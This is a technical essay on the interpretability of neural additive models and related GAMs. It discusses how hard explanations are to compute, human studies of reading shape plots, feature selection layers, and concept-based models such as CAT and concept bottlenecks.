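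For networks of this size, a verifier may not be necessary. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a curve made of straight pieces, so its lowest point is always at the end of a piece. Each layer of n units can multiply the number of pieces by at most n + 1, so a 64-64-32 network has at most 65 × 65 × 33, or about 139,000 pieces. A program could check the ends of all of them. But the limit grows exponentially with the number of layers, so checking every piece would not work for very deep feature networks.

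### Which explanations are hard to compute

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how the difficulty of several explanation tasks depends on the type of curve and the values the features can take. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can do the task in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the model. "Hard" means that no algorithm can guarantee this unless widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false.

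| Task | Few possible values per feature, any GAM | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, NAMs and EBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient subset | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change could flip the class | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Compute SHAP values for a numerical output | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Compute SHAP values for the predicted class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
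| Compute how often the class stays the same when some features vary | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Decide whether a feature can ever change the class | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The first two tasks require only the highest and lowest points of each curve. If a feature has ten possible values, a program can try all ten. For a cubic spline, it can solve for the turning points of each piece, but a deep network's curve can have exponentially many pieces.

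The result for EBMs seems too pessimistic for the models people use in practice. A program can find the minimum of a fitted EBM's curve by scanning its lookup table. The same works for a NAM if the modeller has replaced its curves with tables and predicts from those tables. The guarantee then applies exactly to the model in use. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz likewise recommend restricting features to a limited number of values.

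SHAP values for a NAM's numerical output are hard to compute because they require the exact average of each feature's curve over all possible inputs. An average over the training cases is easy to compute and is usually what a modeller wants. The same method works for a yes-or-no model's log-odds, which are also numerical. SHAP values for the predicted class are harder to compute because the class changes abruptly at the threshold, and the features' effects on it no longer add up.

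Rounding the contributions can help with the class-based tasks when each feature has few possible values. Thirty features with ten values each have 10^30 combinations, but if every contribution is a multiple of 0.1 and the totals lie between −10 and 10, there are only 201 possible totals. A program can add the features one at a time and count how many combinations lead to each total.

The last task, checking whether a feature can ever change the class, is unusual because continuous features can make it easier. With continuous features, the total can usually come arbitrarily close to the threshold, so any feature whose curve isn't flat can change the class in some case. With discrete features, the possible totals might jump from −1 to +1, and a feature that moves the total by only 0.5 would never change the class. Finding out whether a discrete feature can change the class can require checking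 a huge number of combinations.

With continuous features, finding the smallest sufficient subset is easier for a NAM than for an unrestricted neural network, but the other tasks in the table are hard for both.

Interaction terms can remove even that advantage. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset can be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if no term has more than a fixed number of features. Terms can share a feature, so the minimum of their sum may differ from the sum of their minima. In the paper's example, one term is −2 when x2 is 0 and +3 when x2 is 1, while another is +3 when x2 is 0 and −2 when x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, but adding the two minima gives −4.

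A modeller can still add the minima to get a safe answer, though one that may include more features than necessary. In models with all pairs, Refaeli and colleagues found that this method gave shorter explanations than both greedy methods on four of nine datasets. If the interactions link the features only in small separate groups, the algorithm can treat each group as a unit and find the smallest set. In such models, its explanations were the shortest on all nine datasets. For FICO, they contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy methods, but each took almost 12 minutes to compute.

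### The limits of a guarantee for one case

A sufficient subset applies to one applicant and doesn't describe the whole model. Suppose a second applicant is identical except that payment history contributes +0.4 instead of +1.5. The total is then only 0.4, and the smallest sufficient subset also includes years in the job. Nothing in the first applicant's explanation indicated that this feature could matter. That explanation also left out existing debts, which counted against the applicant in the list of contributions.

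The guarantee covers every combination of values within the stated range, including some that may never occur, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. The subset can therefore be longer than realistic cases require. A narrow range can make it shorter. If income may vary by only 1%, it can drop out of the explanation even though a larger fall would reverse the decision, so the bank should state the range along with the subset.

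## Judging whether people can read the model

A sufficient subset may contain only four or five features, but it explains only one decision, and someone who has to approve a model before a bank or hospital uses it needs to know more than that. Duong and colleagues claim that the explanations become unreadable, but they cite no experiment on human readers. Whether the claim is true depends on what the reader is trying to do. The table shows what several tasks require in a NAM with 278 features, such as the one for bird photographs.

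| Task | What the reader has to look at |
|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new case | One point on each of the 278 curves |
| Predict the effect of changing one feature | Two points on one curve |
| Name the most important features | A ranked list |
| Judge one decision | The largest contributions to it |
| Find errors in the model | Possibly all 278 curves |

If the model has no interaction terms, extra features make the first and last tasks longer but hardly affect the other three. A computer normally does the first task, so the number of features matters most to people doing the last one, looking for errors.

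### How long it takes to look at every plot

Suppose a reader spends 30 seconds on each plot. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement.

| Model | Plots | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 4 minutes |
| California Housing with all pairs | 36 | 18 minutes |
| iNaturalist Birds | 278 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 41 hours 40 minutes |
| iNaturalist Birds with all pairs | 38,781 | 323 hours |

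Two or three hours is a reasonable time to spend checking a model that will affect thousands of patients. A full working week is a lot, and nobody would spend 323 hours looking at heat maps. The estimate is too high for yes-or-no features, because each has only two contributions and a reader can read a list of them quickly.

The illustration assumes that the fiftieth plot takes as long as the first. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on this, though only for small models. The researchers recruited 305 people online and gave each of them one set of charts explaining a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features. The instructions told participants to memorize the charts because they would have to answer questions without seeing them.

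Participants took longer when there were more graphs. Abdul and colleagues fitted a formula to the logarithm of the reading time, so each extra graph multiplies the predicted time. If they used the natural logarithm, a typical curve adds about 14%, a straight line about 7%, and a bar showing a straight line's slope about 5%. Twelve curves would then take 2.9 times as long as four, close to the factor of 3 that a fixed time per plot would give.

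The formula can't hold for much larger models, since it implies that 278 curves would take more than a million billion times as long to read as four. Even within its range, it explains only about a third of the variation in reading time.

None of the three other studies of human readers described below varies the number of features up to the hundreds either. Across all four studies, the largest model that participants were asked to take in as a whole had 12 features. It seems very likely that people can't hold 278 curves in their heads, but these experiments did not test that, and it is an inference from reading times and the limits of memory.

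### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that extra features cause trouble for people reading a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how they saw the model.

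In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people guessed the model's output best when they saw two coefficients and worst when they saw eight, even worse than people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result. So a model can become hard to predict at eight features, far fewer than the hundreds that critics of NAMs usually have in mind.

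This result doesn't transfer directly to a NAM. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison that singles out the eight-coefficient group. They also suggest that one coefficient in that group's model may have confused people, because it lowered the price for each additional room. Participants had to multiply eight numbers by their coefficients and add the results, whereas a reader of a NAM can look up each contribution on a plot.

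Abdul and colleagues tested whether plots make this easier. In their main study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations of a house-price model built from 12 features. The first was a linear model drawn as bars, and the second was a GAM drawn as curves. The third, COGAM, mixed the two by straightening or removing some of the curves. Participants studied the charts, drew what they remembered, and then answered what-if questions with the charts in front of them, such as how much the price would change if one feature moved from one value to another.

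| | Linear model | COGAM | GAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Recall from memory | Better | Better | Worst |
| Accuracy on what-if questions | Worst | Middle | Best |

Curves were harder to remember than bars but easier to use. One participant said some curves "didn't seem much different from random noise". People could read two heights off a curve and subtract, whereas with bars they had to do the multiplication themselves, and some found the negative weights confusing.

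Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations requiring less mental effort help people form more accurate mental models. What people remembered fits this conclusion, but the what-if results go against it. A bank employee or doctor can usually keep the plots open, so the what-if results seem more relevant to practice.

These results also come from people who are unusually good at reading charts, since only 21% of the 1,858 people who started the main study passed the required chart-reading test. The questions covered only four features per person, and all three groups saw models of the same 12-feature dataset, so the study compares types of chart and doesn't show what happens as features are added.

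### How the shape of a curve affects the reader

The effort that a plot requires depends heavily on how often the curve changes direction. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading individual plots on a scale from 1 to 9. They used 144 plots from three kinds of GAM, fitted to 20 real datasets, and removed all labels that would show what the feature was. They then looked for a property of the curve that would predict the ratings. The number of kinks, or local peaks and troughs, worked best:

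effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

| Kinks | Predicted effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 |

The first few kinks in a curve add the most to the predicted effort of reading it. In one example, three GAMs produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the same feature. Kruschel and colleagues suggest choosing between the first two on performance, because their predicted efforts are similar, and warn that the third may be too complex to work with.

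The formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings, each taken over at least 12 people. It predicts individual opinions less well. When participants chose the harder of two plots, the formula matched their choice 75% of the time, rated the other plot harder 16% of the time and gave a tie in the rest. The formula predicts effort, not errors, although a preliminary analysis found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted effort.

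Abdul and colleagues' reading times seem to contradict this result. In their formula, each added rising or falling stretch shortens the reading time by about 7% if the number of curves stays the same. But in their charts the number of stretches rose almost in step with the number of curves, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kruschel and colleagues ran a better test by showing one curve per plot and varying its shape.

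The ratings are a reason to build a NAM with ReLUs rather than the jumpier ExUs when both predict about equally well, as on MIMIC-II. A modeller could also count the kinks in every curve automatically and increase the regularization if there are too many, but this may remove a real feature of the data, such as the drops in risk just past certain blood pressures. Smoothing only the plot would be worse, because it would then no longer describe the model exactly.

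The ratings can't give a score for a whole model. A straight line has a predicted effort of 1.7, so adding the ratings for a hundred straight lines would give 170, on a scale that ends at 9. Kruschel and colleagues say they did not study the effort of interpreting several features at once.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign that understanding a model helps people trust it at the right times. On ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were more accurate than the participants' own, so participants would have done better to follow it closely. But those who saw two coefficients followed it no more closely than those who saw a black box with eight features.

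The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment found the same result, but the third, in which people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, found no difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people by showing some of them a message that the apartment was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. With it, the difference essentially disappeared. This supports the explanation and suggests a simple remedy: warning users about unusual cases. Another remedy is to ask users for their own estimate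 first.

Additive models are prone to this mistake. The model added the same amount for a third bathroom however many bedrooms there were, so it was missing an interaction. A NAM without pair terms could make the same mistake even if its curves for bathrooms and bedrooms both looked sensible, and a reader who carefully checked each plot on its own would not find it.

However, the researchers could design this test because they had seen the large coefficient for bathrooms and knew where the model would fail. They had time to study the model before anyone used it, while the participants were trying to price one apartment. Plots may therefore be more useful for reviewing a model in advance than for helping people make individual decisions.

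Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) studied such a review in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. They trained a GAM with pair terms on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III to predict deaths in hospital. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction and then examined eight of the model's 68 plots. Half of these were heat maps, and the researchers had chosen four of the eight because they contradicted medical knowledge.

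The doctors judged statements about each plot, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They typically said they were "certain" they understood the plot, the second-highest of seven levels. That is a good result for a short introduction, but a full review involves many such judgements. Each plot came with three to five statements, so if the errors were independent, a doctor would get all the statements right on only about half of the plots.

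The doctors disagreed more when asked which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out of the final model. A doctor can see exactly what a curve shows and still not know whether it is wrong. The pneumonia model, for example, clearly shows a lower risk for patients with asthma, but to judge that result a reader has to think of the extra care these patients receive. This difficulty would exist even in a model with a single feature.

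Hegselmann and colleagues reduced the 714 features in the standard version of the prediction task to 34 so that there would be fewer plots. This lowered the GAM's AUC from 0.872 to 0.851. They also kept only 34 of the 561 possible feature pairs, which made almost no further difference. The doctors' results are therefore encouraging for a model already cut down for human readers, but they don't show how well doctors would cope with 714 curves.

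### Reading only some of the plots

A reviewer can save time by ranking the plots and starting with the most important. This works well if a few features dominate. Suppose the features are independent and each feature's contribution has half the standard deviation of the one before. The first three then account for 98% of the variance in the total.

Reading only the most important plots works badly if there are many small effects. Suppose the top feature's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. Its variance is 0.25, while the others' variances add up to 1, so a reviewer who reads only the top plot misses 80% of the variance in the predictions. The modeller can check how much the unread curves matter by setting them all to zero and measuring how much the predictions change on test cases.

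The choice of ranking also matters. A modeller can rank features by the average size or the variance of their centred contributions. Zhang and colleagues also describe the variance ranking. For example, a disease might affect 1% of patients and raise their log-odds of death by 4. After centring, it would contribute +3.96 for those patients and −0.04 for everyone else.

| Feature | Average size | Variance |
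|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Common feature that contributes +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first measure ranks the rare disease below a feature that hardly matters to anyone, and the second ranks it well above. A reviewer looking for dangerous errors should use the variance, or also check each feature's largest contribution.

Correlated features can make either measure misleading. If thirty blood tests all reflect kidney function, the output penalty may spread an effect of 1.5 on the log-odds evenly among them. Each curve then contributes only 0.05 and ranks near the bottom, although kidney function may be one of the strongest influences on the prediction. Correlated features can also rank too high. In the earlier example with a duplicated measurement, curves of 10x and −7x would both rank near the top, although their combined effect is only 3x. Zhang and colleagues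 say that flexible models such as NAMs make this kind of dependence worse than splines do. Ranking correlated features by their combined contribution avoids both errors. A further step is to group them in the model itself.

A ranking also leaves the low-ranked curves in the model, where they still affect predictions, so a reviewer who has read 20 of 278 plots has checked only part of the model. To get a 20-feature model, the modeller has to remove the other features and train again.

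Reviewers can also save time by dividing the plots among themselves. Ten reviewers could each finish their share of 278 plots in about 14 minutes, and a heart specialist could take the plots about the heart. This works well for finding errors that show up in a single curve, such as the drop at 332 in the MIMIC-II oxygen plot.

Dividing the plots among reviewers doesn't suit errors that involve several curves. In Siems and colleagues' housing models, the effects of population and number of households largely cancelled out. If each curve had gone to a different reviewer, both would have reported a strong effect and neither would have known about the cancellation. Correlated features should therefore go to the same reviewer. The disagreements among the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study suggest that each plot also needs at least two reviewers, because otherwise the verdict may depend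 on who receives it. For 278 plots, that doubles the total reviewing time to about four and a half hours.

Many small effects are less of a problem when reviewers share the work, since somebody looks at every curve. But a bias too slight to notice in any one of a hundred curves can still add up. If each curve raises the log-odds for the same group of patients by 0.02, the total is 2, which multiplies their odds by more than seven. A computer can detect this by adding up the contributions for different groups of patients, without anyone reading a plot.

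### Using a language model as a reader

A language model could also read the curves and summarize them for a person. Additive models suit this because a modeller can turn each curve into a short table of feature values and contributions. With 64 points per curve, the tables for 278 features would contain fewer than 18,000 pairs of numbers. If the model has no interaction terms, the language model can also read one curve at a time, because each contribution depends on only one feature.

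However, the summary can misrepresent the model, as a LIME explanation can. It might misplace a jump or leave out a narrow drop to save space. Background knowledge could cause subtler errors. A language model that has learned that asthma is dangerous might usefully flag the pneumonia model's asthma curve as suspicious, but it might also wrongly report that the curve shows the expected higher risk. It might also give a convincing medical reason for the unexplained drop in risk near a bilirubin level of 35, even though the drop may be noise.

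None of the four studies above tested language models, so a modeller who wants to use one to summarise curves should first test it on those curves. A short program can check many of its statements by finding a curve's lowest point, direction and largest jump and comparing them with the summary. The modeller can also turn the age curve upside down and ask for a new summary. If the new summary still has risk rising with age, it is based on the feature's name and not on the curve. The modeller could also add a false drop to some of the curves and count how often the language model misses it. Another test would be to give the language model the statements that Hegselmann and colleagues wrote for their doctors and compare its score with the doctors' 83%.

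Judgements about whether a curve makes medical sense are harder to check, so it is safer to use the language model only to decide which plots people should read first. If it flags 30 of the 278 plots, a doctor can look at them in 15 minutes. The doctor should also look at a random sample of the rest. If a tenth of the unflagged plots contained errors, a doctor who looked at 20 of them would have an 88% chance, or slightly more, of finding at least one bad plot, provided they recognized the error when they saw it.

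## Selecting features or grouping them into concepts

A modeller can shorten the model by selecting features or by grouping them into concepts, whereas ranking the curves or sharing them among reviewers leaves its length unchanged. Selection removes most of the features and keeps one exact curve for each of the rest. Grouping keeps all the features in the model, but the reader sees a function of, say, six quantities instead of 126.

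### A layer that chooses features during training

Kishimoto and colleagues build selection into the training of a NAM. The modeller first decides how many feature networks to have, for example 50 for a dataset with 784 features. Each network gets its own list of 784 trainable scores, one per feature. As in Koike's BAM, the network's input is at first an average of all the features, with weights that entmax computes from the scores. In the version that Kishimoto and colleagues use, a feature with score s gets the weight

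weight = max(0, s/(2T) − c)²

where T is the temperature and c is whatever constant makes the weights add up to 1. The table shows the weights for three features with scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.

| Temperature | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-scoring feature gets all the weight once its score exceeds the next one by at least twice the temperature. Kishimoto and colleagues lower the temperature steadily from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4,000 updates, so by the end a lead of 0.02 is enough. They then fix each network's highest-scoring feature as its only input and continue training.

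The gradual start is necessary because backpropagation can adjust weights but not an all-or-nothing choice. While the weights are still mixed, the score of a feature that helps to reduce the loss rises. After the choice is fixed, each curve belongs to a single feature, and the plots are as exact as those of any other NAM. If two networks end up with the same feature, the modeller can add their curves together.

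*Sparse Neural Additive Model* instead uses a penalty called the group lasso, which treats all the weights in one feature network as a group and penalizes the square root of their summed squares. Ordinary weight decay pulls a weight toward zero less strongly as it shrinks, but the group lasso keeps pulling, so it can bring all the weights in a network to exactly zero. The modeller sets the strength of the penalty instead of the number of features.

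### What selection costs in accuracy

Kishimoto and colleagues tested NAMs with 50 and 500 networks on their six datasets. For comparison, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the class, to choose features before training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data. The last column shows logistic regression with all the features.

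| Dataset | Features | NAM, all | NAM, 500 learned | NAM, 50 learned | NAM, 500 chosen beforehand | NAM, 50 chosen beforehand | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 561 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 92.8 | 98.2 |
| ISOLET | 617 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 95.9 | 74.7 | 95.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 86.1 | 56.7 | 84.7 |
| Epsilon | 2,000 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 88.4 | 80.1 | 89.9 |
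| guillermo | 4,296 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 97.9 |

Fashion-MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing, and each pixel is a feature. Reducing the number of pixels from 784 to 500 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. Reducing it to 50 lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, or about 430 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

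Choosing the 50 pixels beforehand is far worse, at 56.7%, probably because mutual information scores each pixel on its own. Ten neighbouring pixels in the middle of a shirt may all score highly, although the tenth adds almost nothing to the other nine. The learned scores depend on the loss of the whole model, and a pixel that only repeats another does little to reduce that loss.

With 500 features, this advantage disappears. Learned selection is better on three datasets, and selecting by mutual information is better on the other three. On guillermo, mutual information is better even with 50 features. The selection layer is therefore mainly useful for choosing a short list of features, and a simple filter may do just as well for a long one.

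Logistic regression with all the features beats the 50-curve NAM on every dataset except guillermo. On Fashion-MNIST, 784 straight lines per class are more accurate than 50 flexible curves. It therefore makes sense to fit a linear model before selecting features, to see how much accuracy is lost by using fewer of them.

These results are older than the paper's 2026 preprint suggests. The researchers' group announced the paper's acceptance to a May 2024 conference in Shirakawa Lab's *Accepted to PAKDD 2024* (2024). The software and the models used for comparison date from that period or earlier, and the newest additive models among them are from 2022. Reducing the features from 784 to 50 should still have the same effect, but the results don't show how a NAM with feature selection would compare with the strongest models of 2026.

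### Why 500 curves are still too many

On Gisette, selecting 500 of the 5,000 features reduces the NAM from 33.6 million parameters to 5.9 million. Kishimoto and colleagues found that the speed of their method hardly depended on the number of features, which makes it practical for large datasets. The method also allowed them to include 500 selected pairs of features, which raised the accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 89.5%.

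A person who spent 30 seconds on each plot would still need more than four hours to read 500 of them. Fashion-MNIST also has ten classes, and each curve has a separate weight for each class, which can stretch the curve or turn it upside down. A reader of the 500-curve model therefore also has 5,000 weights to consider. The 50-curve model would take 25 minutes, plus the time to consider its 500 weights.

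Even 50 curves would mean little here, because each one shows how the brightness of a single pixel changes the scores for shirts, sandals and so on. Nobody can judge whether such a curve is right. Selecting fewer features doesn't make the remaining ones more meaningful.

A short list can also mislead people about the features it leaves out. When two features carry the same information, the model needs only one, and which one it uses may depend on the random start, as with latitude and longitude in Siems and colleagues' housing models. Kishimoto and colleagues report the average accuracy of ten runs, but not whether the runs chose the same features. A modeller can check this by comparing the features chosen in two runs. Two random choices of 50 features out of 784 would share about three. If two equally accurate models share only ten or fifteen, each list is one of many that would have worked,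 and a feature's absence is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

### How CAT groups features

Duong and colleagues argue that people explain decisions with broad concepts, such as a patient's diet or medical history. CAT applies this idea in three steps:

1. The user sorts the features into groups, using their names and descriptions. For a dataset of 275,598 Airbnb rentals, Duong and colleagues sorted 126 features into six groups: amenities (100 features), host (7), reviews (7), location (5), property (4) and listing rules such as the minimum stay (3).
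2. A separate network for each group, called an encoder, turns all the group's features into one number. The encoders have the same 64-64-32 layers as a standard feature network but take several inputs. The user doesn't supply correct values for the numbers.
3. A polynomial combines the six numbers, z1 to z6, into a prediction.

Training adjusts the encoders and the polynomial together. The second-order polynomial is

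prediction = b + w1 z1 + ... + w6 z6 + w11 z1² + w12 z1 z2 + ... + w66 z6²

It has 27 terms besides the constant: six single concepts, six squares and 15 products of two concepts. A third-order version has 83.

Like SPAM, CAT doesn't store the coefficients directly. It uses Tucker decomposition, which rebuilds a large table of numbers from a small table, called the core, and some short lists. For a single numerical outcome, the coefficient for concepts i and j is in effect

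wij = sum over a and b of gab × pia × qjb

Each concept has two lists of r numbers, p and q, and all pairs share the core g. With r = 8, a polynomial over 1,000 inputs would need about 16,000 numbers for its second-order terms instead of a million. SPAM has no core, so it can't combine the numbers in its lists as freely.

With only six concepts, decomposing the polynomial saves no parameters. The Airbnb model has 48,742 parameters. If the encoders use batch normalization, they account for 48,006, leaving 736 for a polynomial with only 27 coefficients. CAT is small because 126 features share six encoders. Adding a feature to a group adds 64 parameters, while adding one to a standard NAM requires a new network with 6,401.

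### Accuracy and size

Duong and colleagues tested CAT on four tabular datasets and two image datasets. The first column below shows the error in predicting rental prices, and the others show the percentage of correct answers. UCI-HAR contains the same phone recordings as HAR above, divided differently into training and test data.

| | Airbnb (error) | COMPAS | Diabetes | UCI-HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
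| Features | 126 | 6 | 176 | 561 |
| Groups | 6 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| NAM | 0.668 | 67.0 | 82.4 | 97.9 |
| EBM | 0.634 | 67.1 | 82.7 | 98.7 |
| SPAM, third order | 0.556 | 66.9 | 82.7 | 98.0 |
| CAT, second order | 0.549 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| CAT, third order | 0.546 | 67.9 | 83.0 | 98.3 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.544 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 98.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.513 | 67.1 | 82.6 | 98.0 |

CAT's one large gain over the NAM is on Airbnb, and it comes from interactions. CAT's encoders let features in the same group interact, and its polynomial lets the groups interact. When Duong and colleagues replaced the NAM's feature networks with group encoders but still only added up the outputs, the error fell from 0.668 to 0.607, about halfway to CAT's. SPAM, which has interactions but no groups, comes close to CAT.

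The other gains are small. On COMPAS, the best CAT model scores 0.9 points higher than the NAM, a difference of about six of the 617 people in the test data. All scores are averages of three runs, and Duong and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

CAT has fewer parameters than the NAM on all four tables, but it isn't always the smallest model. On Airbnb, the EBM has 28,000 parameters, CAT 49,000, the NBM 77,000 and the NAM 823,000. On UCI-HAR, the NBM has 124,000 and CAT 161,000.

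### Reading the Airbnb model

Duong and colleagues use the Airbnb model as a case study and rank its 27 terms by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and dividing by the standard deviation of the price. Location and property rank highest, and the strongest interactions are between property and location and between amenities and location. They say this mirrors how people think about rent. They also note that a second-order SPAM would need 8,127 terms. That count is fair for a model with every pair of features, but a plain NAM would have only 126 curves.

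They found the ranking in the case study plausible, but they didn't test whether anyone could use the 27 terms to predict, check or correct the model.

In the published plots, the location number runs from about −0.8 to −0.2 and has no unit. An encoder could double its output or reverse its sign, and the polynomial could compensate without changing any prediction. So a reader of the polynomial can't tell from the number alone whether −0.5 is a good location.

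A single-concept term can even have the opposite sign to the concept's full effect on the prediction. The term for location is 1.73 × z6, so on its own, this term adds 0.17 to the predicted price when the location number rises by 0.1. But location also appears in a square and in five products. For a rental near the middle of the plotted ranges, with −2 for amenities, 0.5 for host, 0.1 for listing rules, 0.25 for reviews, −1 for property and −0.5 for location, raising the location number to −0.4 lowers the prediction by 0.48.

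This happens because a coefficient such as 1.73 gives the slope when all the concepts are zero, and most of the plotted ranges lie well away from zero. The modeller can fix this by subtracting each concept's average and recalculating the coefficients. Each single-concept term then gives the slope for a typical rental, as the functional ANOVA rule does for interactions in a GAM. The ranking of the 27 terms could also change.

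### What a group's name leaves out

The main objection to CAT, which better scaling wouldn't remove, is that each encoder is an ordinary neural network. Its inputs mix freely, so no curve shows what one of them does. Suppose a host wants to know how much adding wifi would change the predicted price. In a NAM, that is the difference between two points on the wifi curve. In CAT, wifi's effect on the amenities number depends on the other 99 amenities, and the effect of that number on the price depends on the five other concepts. The explanation is exact from the six numbers to the price, but not from the 126 features to the six numbers, where about 98% of the parameters are.

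A group's name doesn't show what its number measures either, only which columns the encoder computed it from. The amenities group includes heating, which is more common in cold cities, so the amenities number could partly measure location. The host group includes the host's own location, which usually reveals where the rental is.

The problem is more obvious when Duong and colleagues predict gender from photographs of celebrities. An automatic method extracts nine numbers with names such as skin tone and hair length. Skin tone influences the prediction most, with darker tones pointing to men, and they describe this as close to human reasoning. But the skin tone number could also reflect make-up or lighting, and the explanation doesn't show whether it does.

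Grouping features can hide what a reviewer is looking for. On COMPAS, CAT merges age, sex and race into one demographic number. Agarwal and colleagues' NAM has a separate curve for race, which people can inspect and delete. CAT has no such curve, and deleting its demographic number would also remove age. COMPAS has only six features, so the NAM was already small enough to read without grouping.

The best reply is that CAT still limits what can influence each number. The location encoder receives only five named columns, so changing a rental's cleaning score can't affect its location number. An unrestricted network doesn't guarantee this. A manager who wants an overview of a model with hundreds of features may only want to know that location and property matter most, and 27 terms are much easier to survey than 126 curves with selected pairs. Small groups can also be checked in full. For example,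 if a group contains only latitude and longitude, one heat map shows everything its encoder does.

A modeller could also build each encoder as a small NAM. The location number would then be a sum of curves, which a reader could inspect for more detail than the six numbers give. This would rule out interactions within a group, which were responsible for much of CAT's gain on Airbnb, so it would probably reduce accuracy.

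An ordinary NAM can give a short explanation of a single prediction without any encoders. The modeller adds up the feature contributions by group, for example +0.3 for amenities and +0.5 for location. The subtotals are exact and have the same unit as the prediction, and a reader can break each one down into the contributions of its features. They don't shorten the description of the whole model, because a subtotal has no single curve of its own. But many people who ask for concepts want to understand one decision, and for them subtotals are the simpler solution.

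### Concepts with human labels

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, use concepts defined by people. Experts label the training cases, for example by marking which X-rays show bone spurs. One part of the model learns to predict these labels from the raw input, and another predicts the outcome from the concepts. The labels let researchers measure how often the model is right about bone spurs, and a doctor who sees a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction. CAT doesn't allow this kind of measurement or correction, because its numbers have no correct values.

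Radenovic and colleagues classify birds with an additive model whose inputs are scores for labelled concepts. A standard image network, ResNet50, first computes 2,048 numbers for each position of a 14 by 14 grid over the photograph. Linear classifiers then score every position for attributes such as orange legs, striped wings or a needle-shaped beak. Radenovic and colleagues trained these classifiers on the CUB collection, where people had marked the parts of each bird and labelled their attributes. The highest score on the grid becomes the photograph's score for that attribute, and the additive model predicts the species from the resulting 278 scores.

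As in CAT, the explanation shows exactly how the attribute scores produce the predicted species, but not how the pixels produce the scores. Unlike in CAT, anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the bird has orange legs. iNaturalist, the second collection, had no attribute labels, so Radenovic and colleagues reused the classifiers from CUB. A reader can still check individual photographs there, but measuring the accuracy of the attributes would require labelling some photographs first.

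On iNaturalist, the NAM identifies 41.9% of the birds correctly, and an unrestricted network with the same 278 concept scores identifies 45.8%. Most of the NAM's errors therefore can't be due to its additive form. The concept scores probably don't contain enough information to tell 1,486 species apart.

Duong and colleagues avoid concept labels because these labels are expensive and unavailable for many tables. They also left labelled concept models out of their comparison, so there is no direct test of CAT against one.

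In tabular data, some concepts are easier to obtain because the field already has an accepted formula for them, such as body mass index or a clinical severity score. The modeller can use the formula's result as a single feature in place of its inputs. The model then has fewer features, and anyone can still trace the concept back to the measurements.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A labelled concept can be accurate and still carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a doctor treats every patient who has a fever, a cough or both, and that each symptom independently affects half of the patients. A model's number for fever might come out like this:

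| Patient | Fever number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, with or without a cough | 0.9 | Yes |
| Cough only | 0.3 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.1 | No |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model correctly identifies which patients have a fever. But the fever number alone also determines treatment, because every patient above 0.2 is treated. A NAM's curve for fever could jump at 0.2, and a reader could not tell that the jump reflects coughs. A doctor who corrected a 0.3 to 0 could turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

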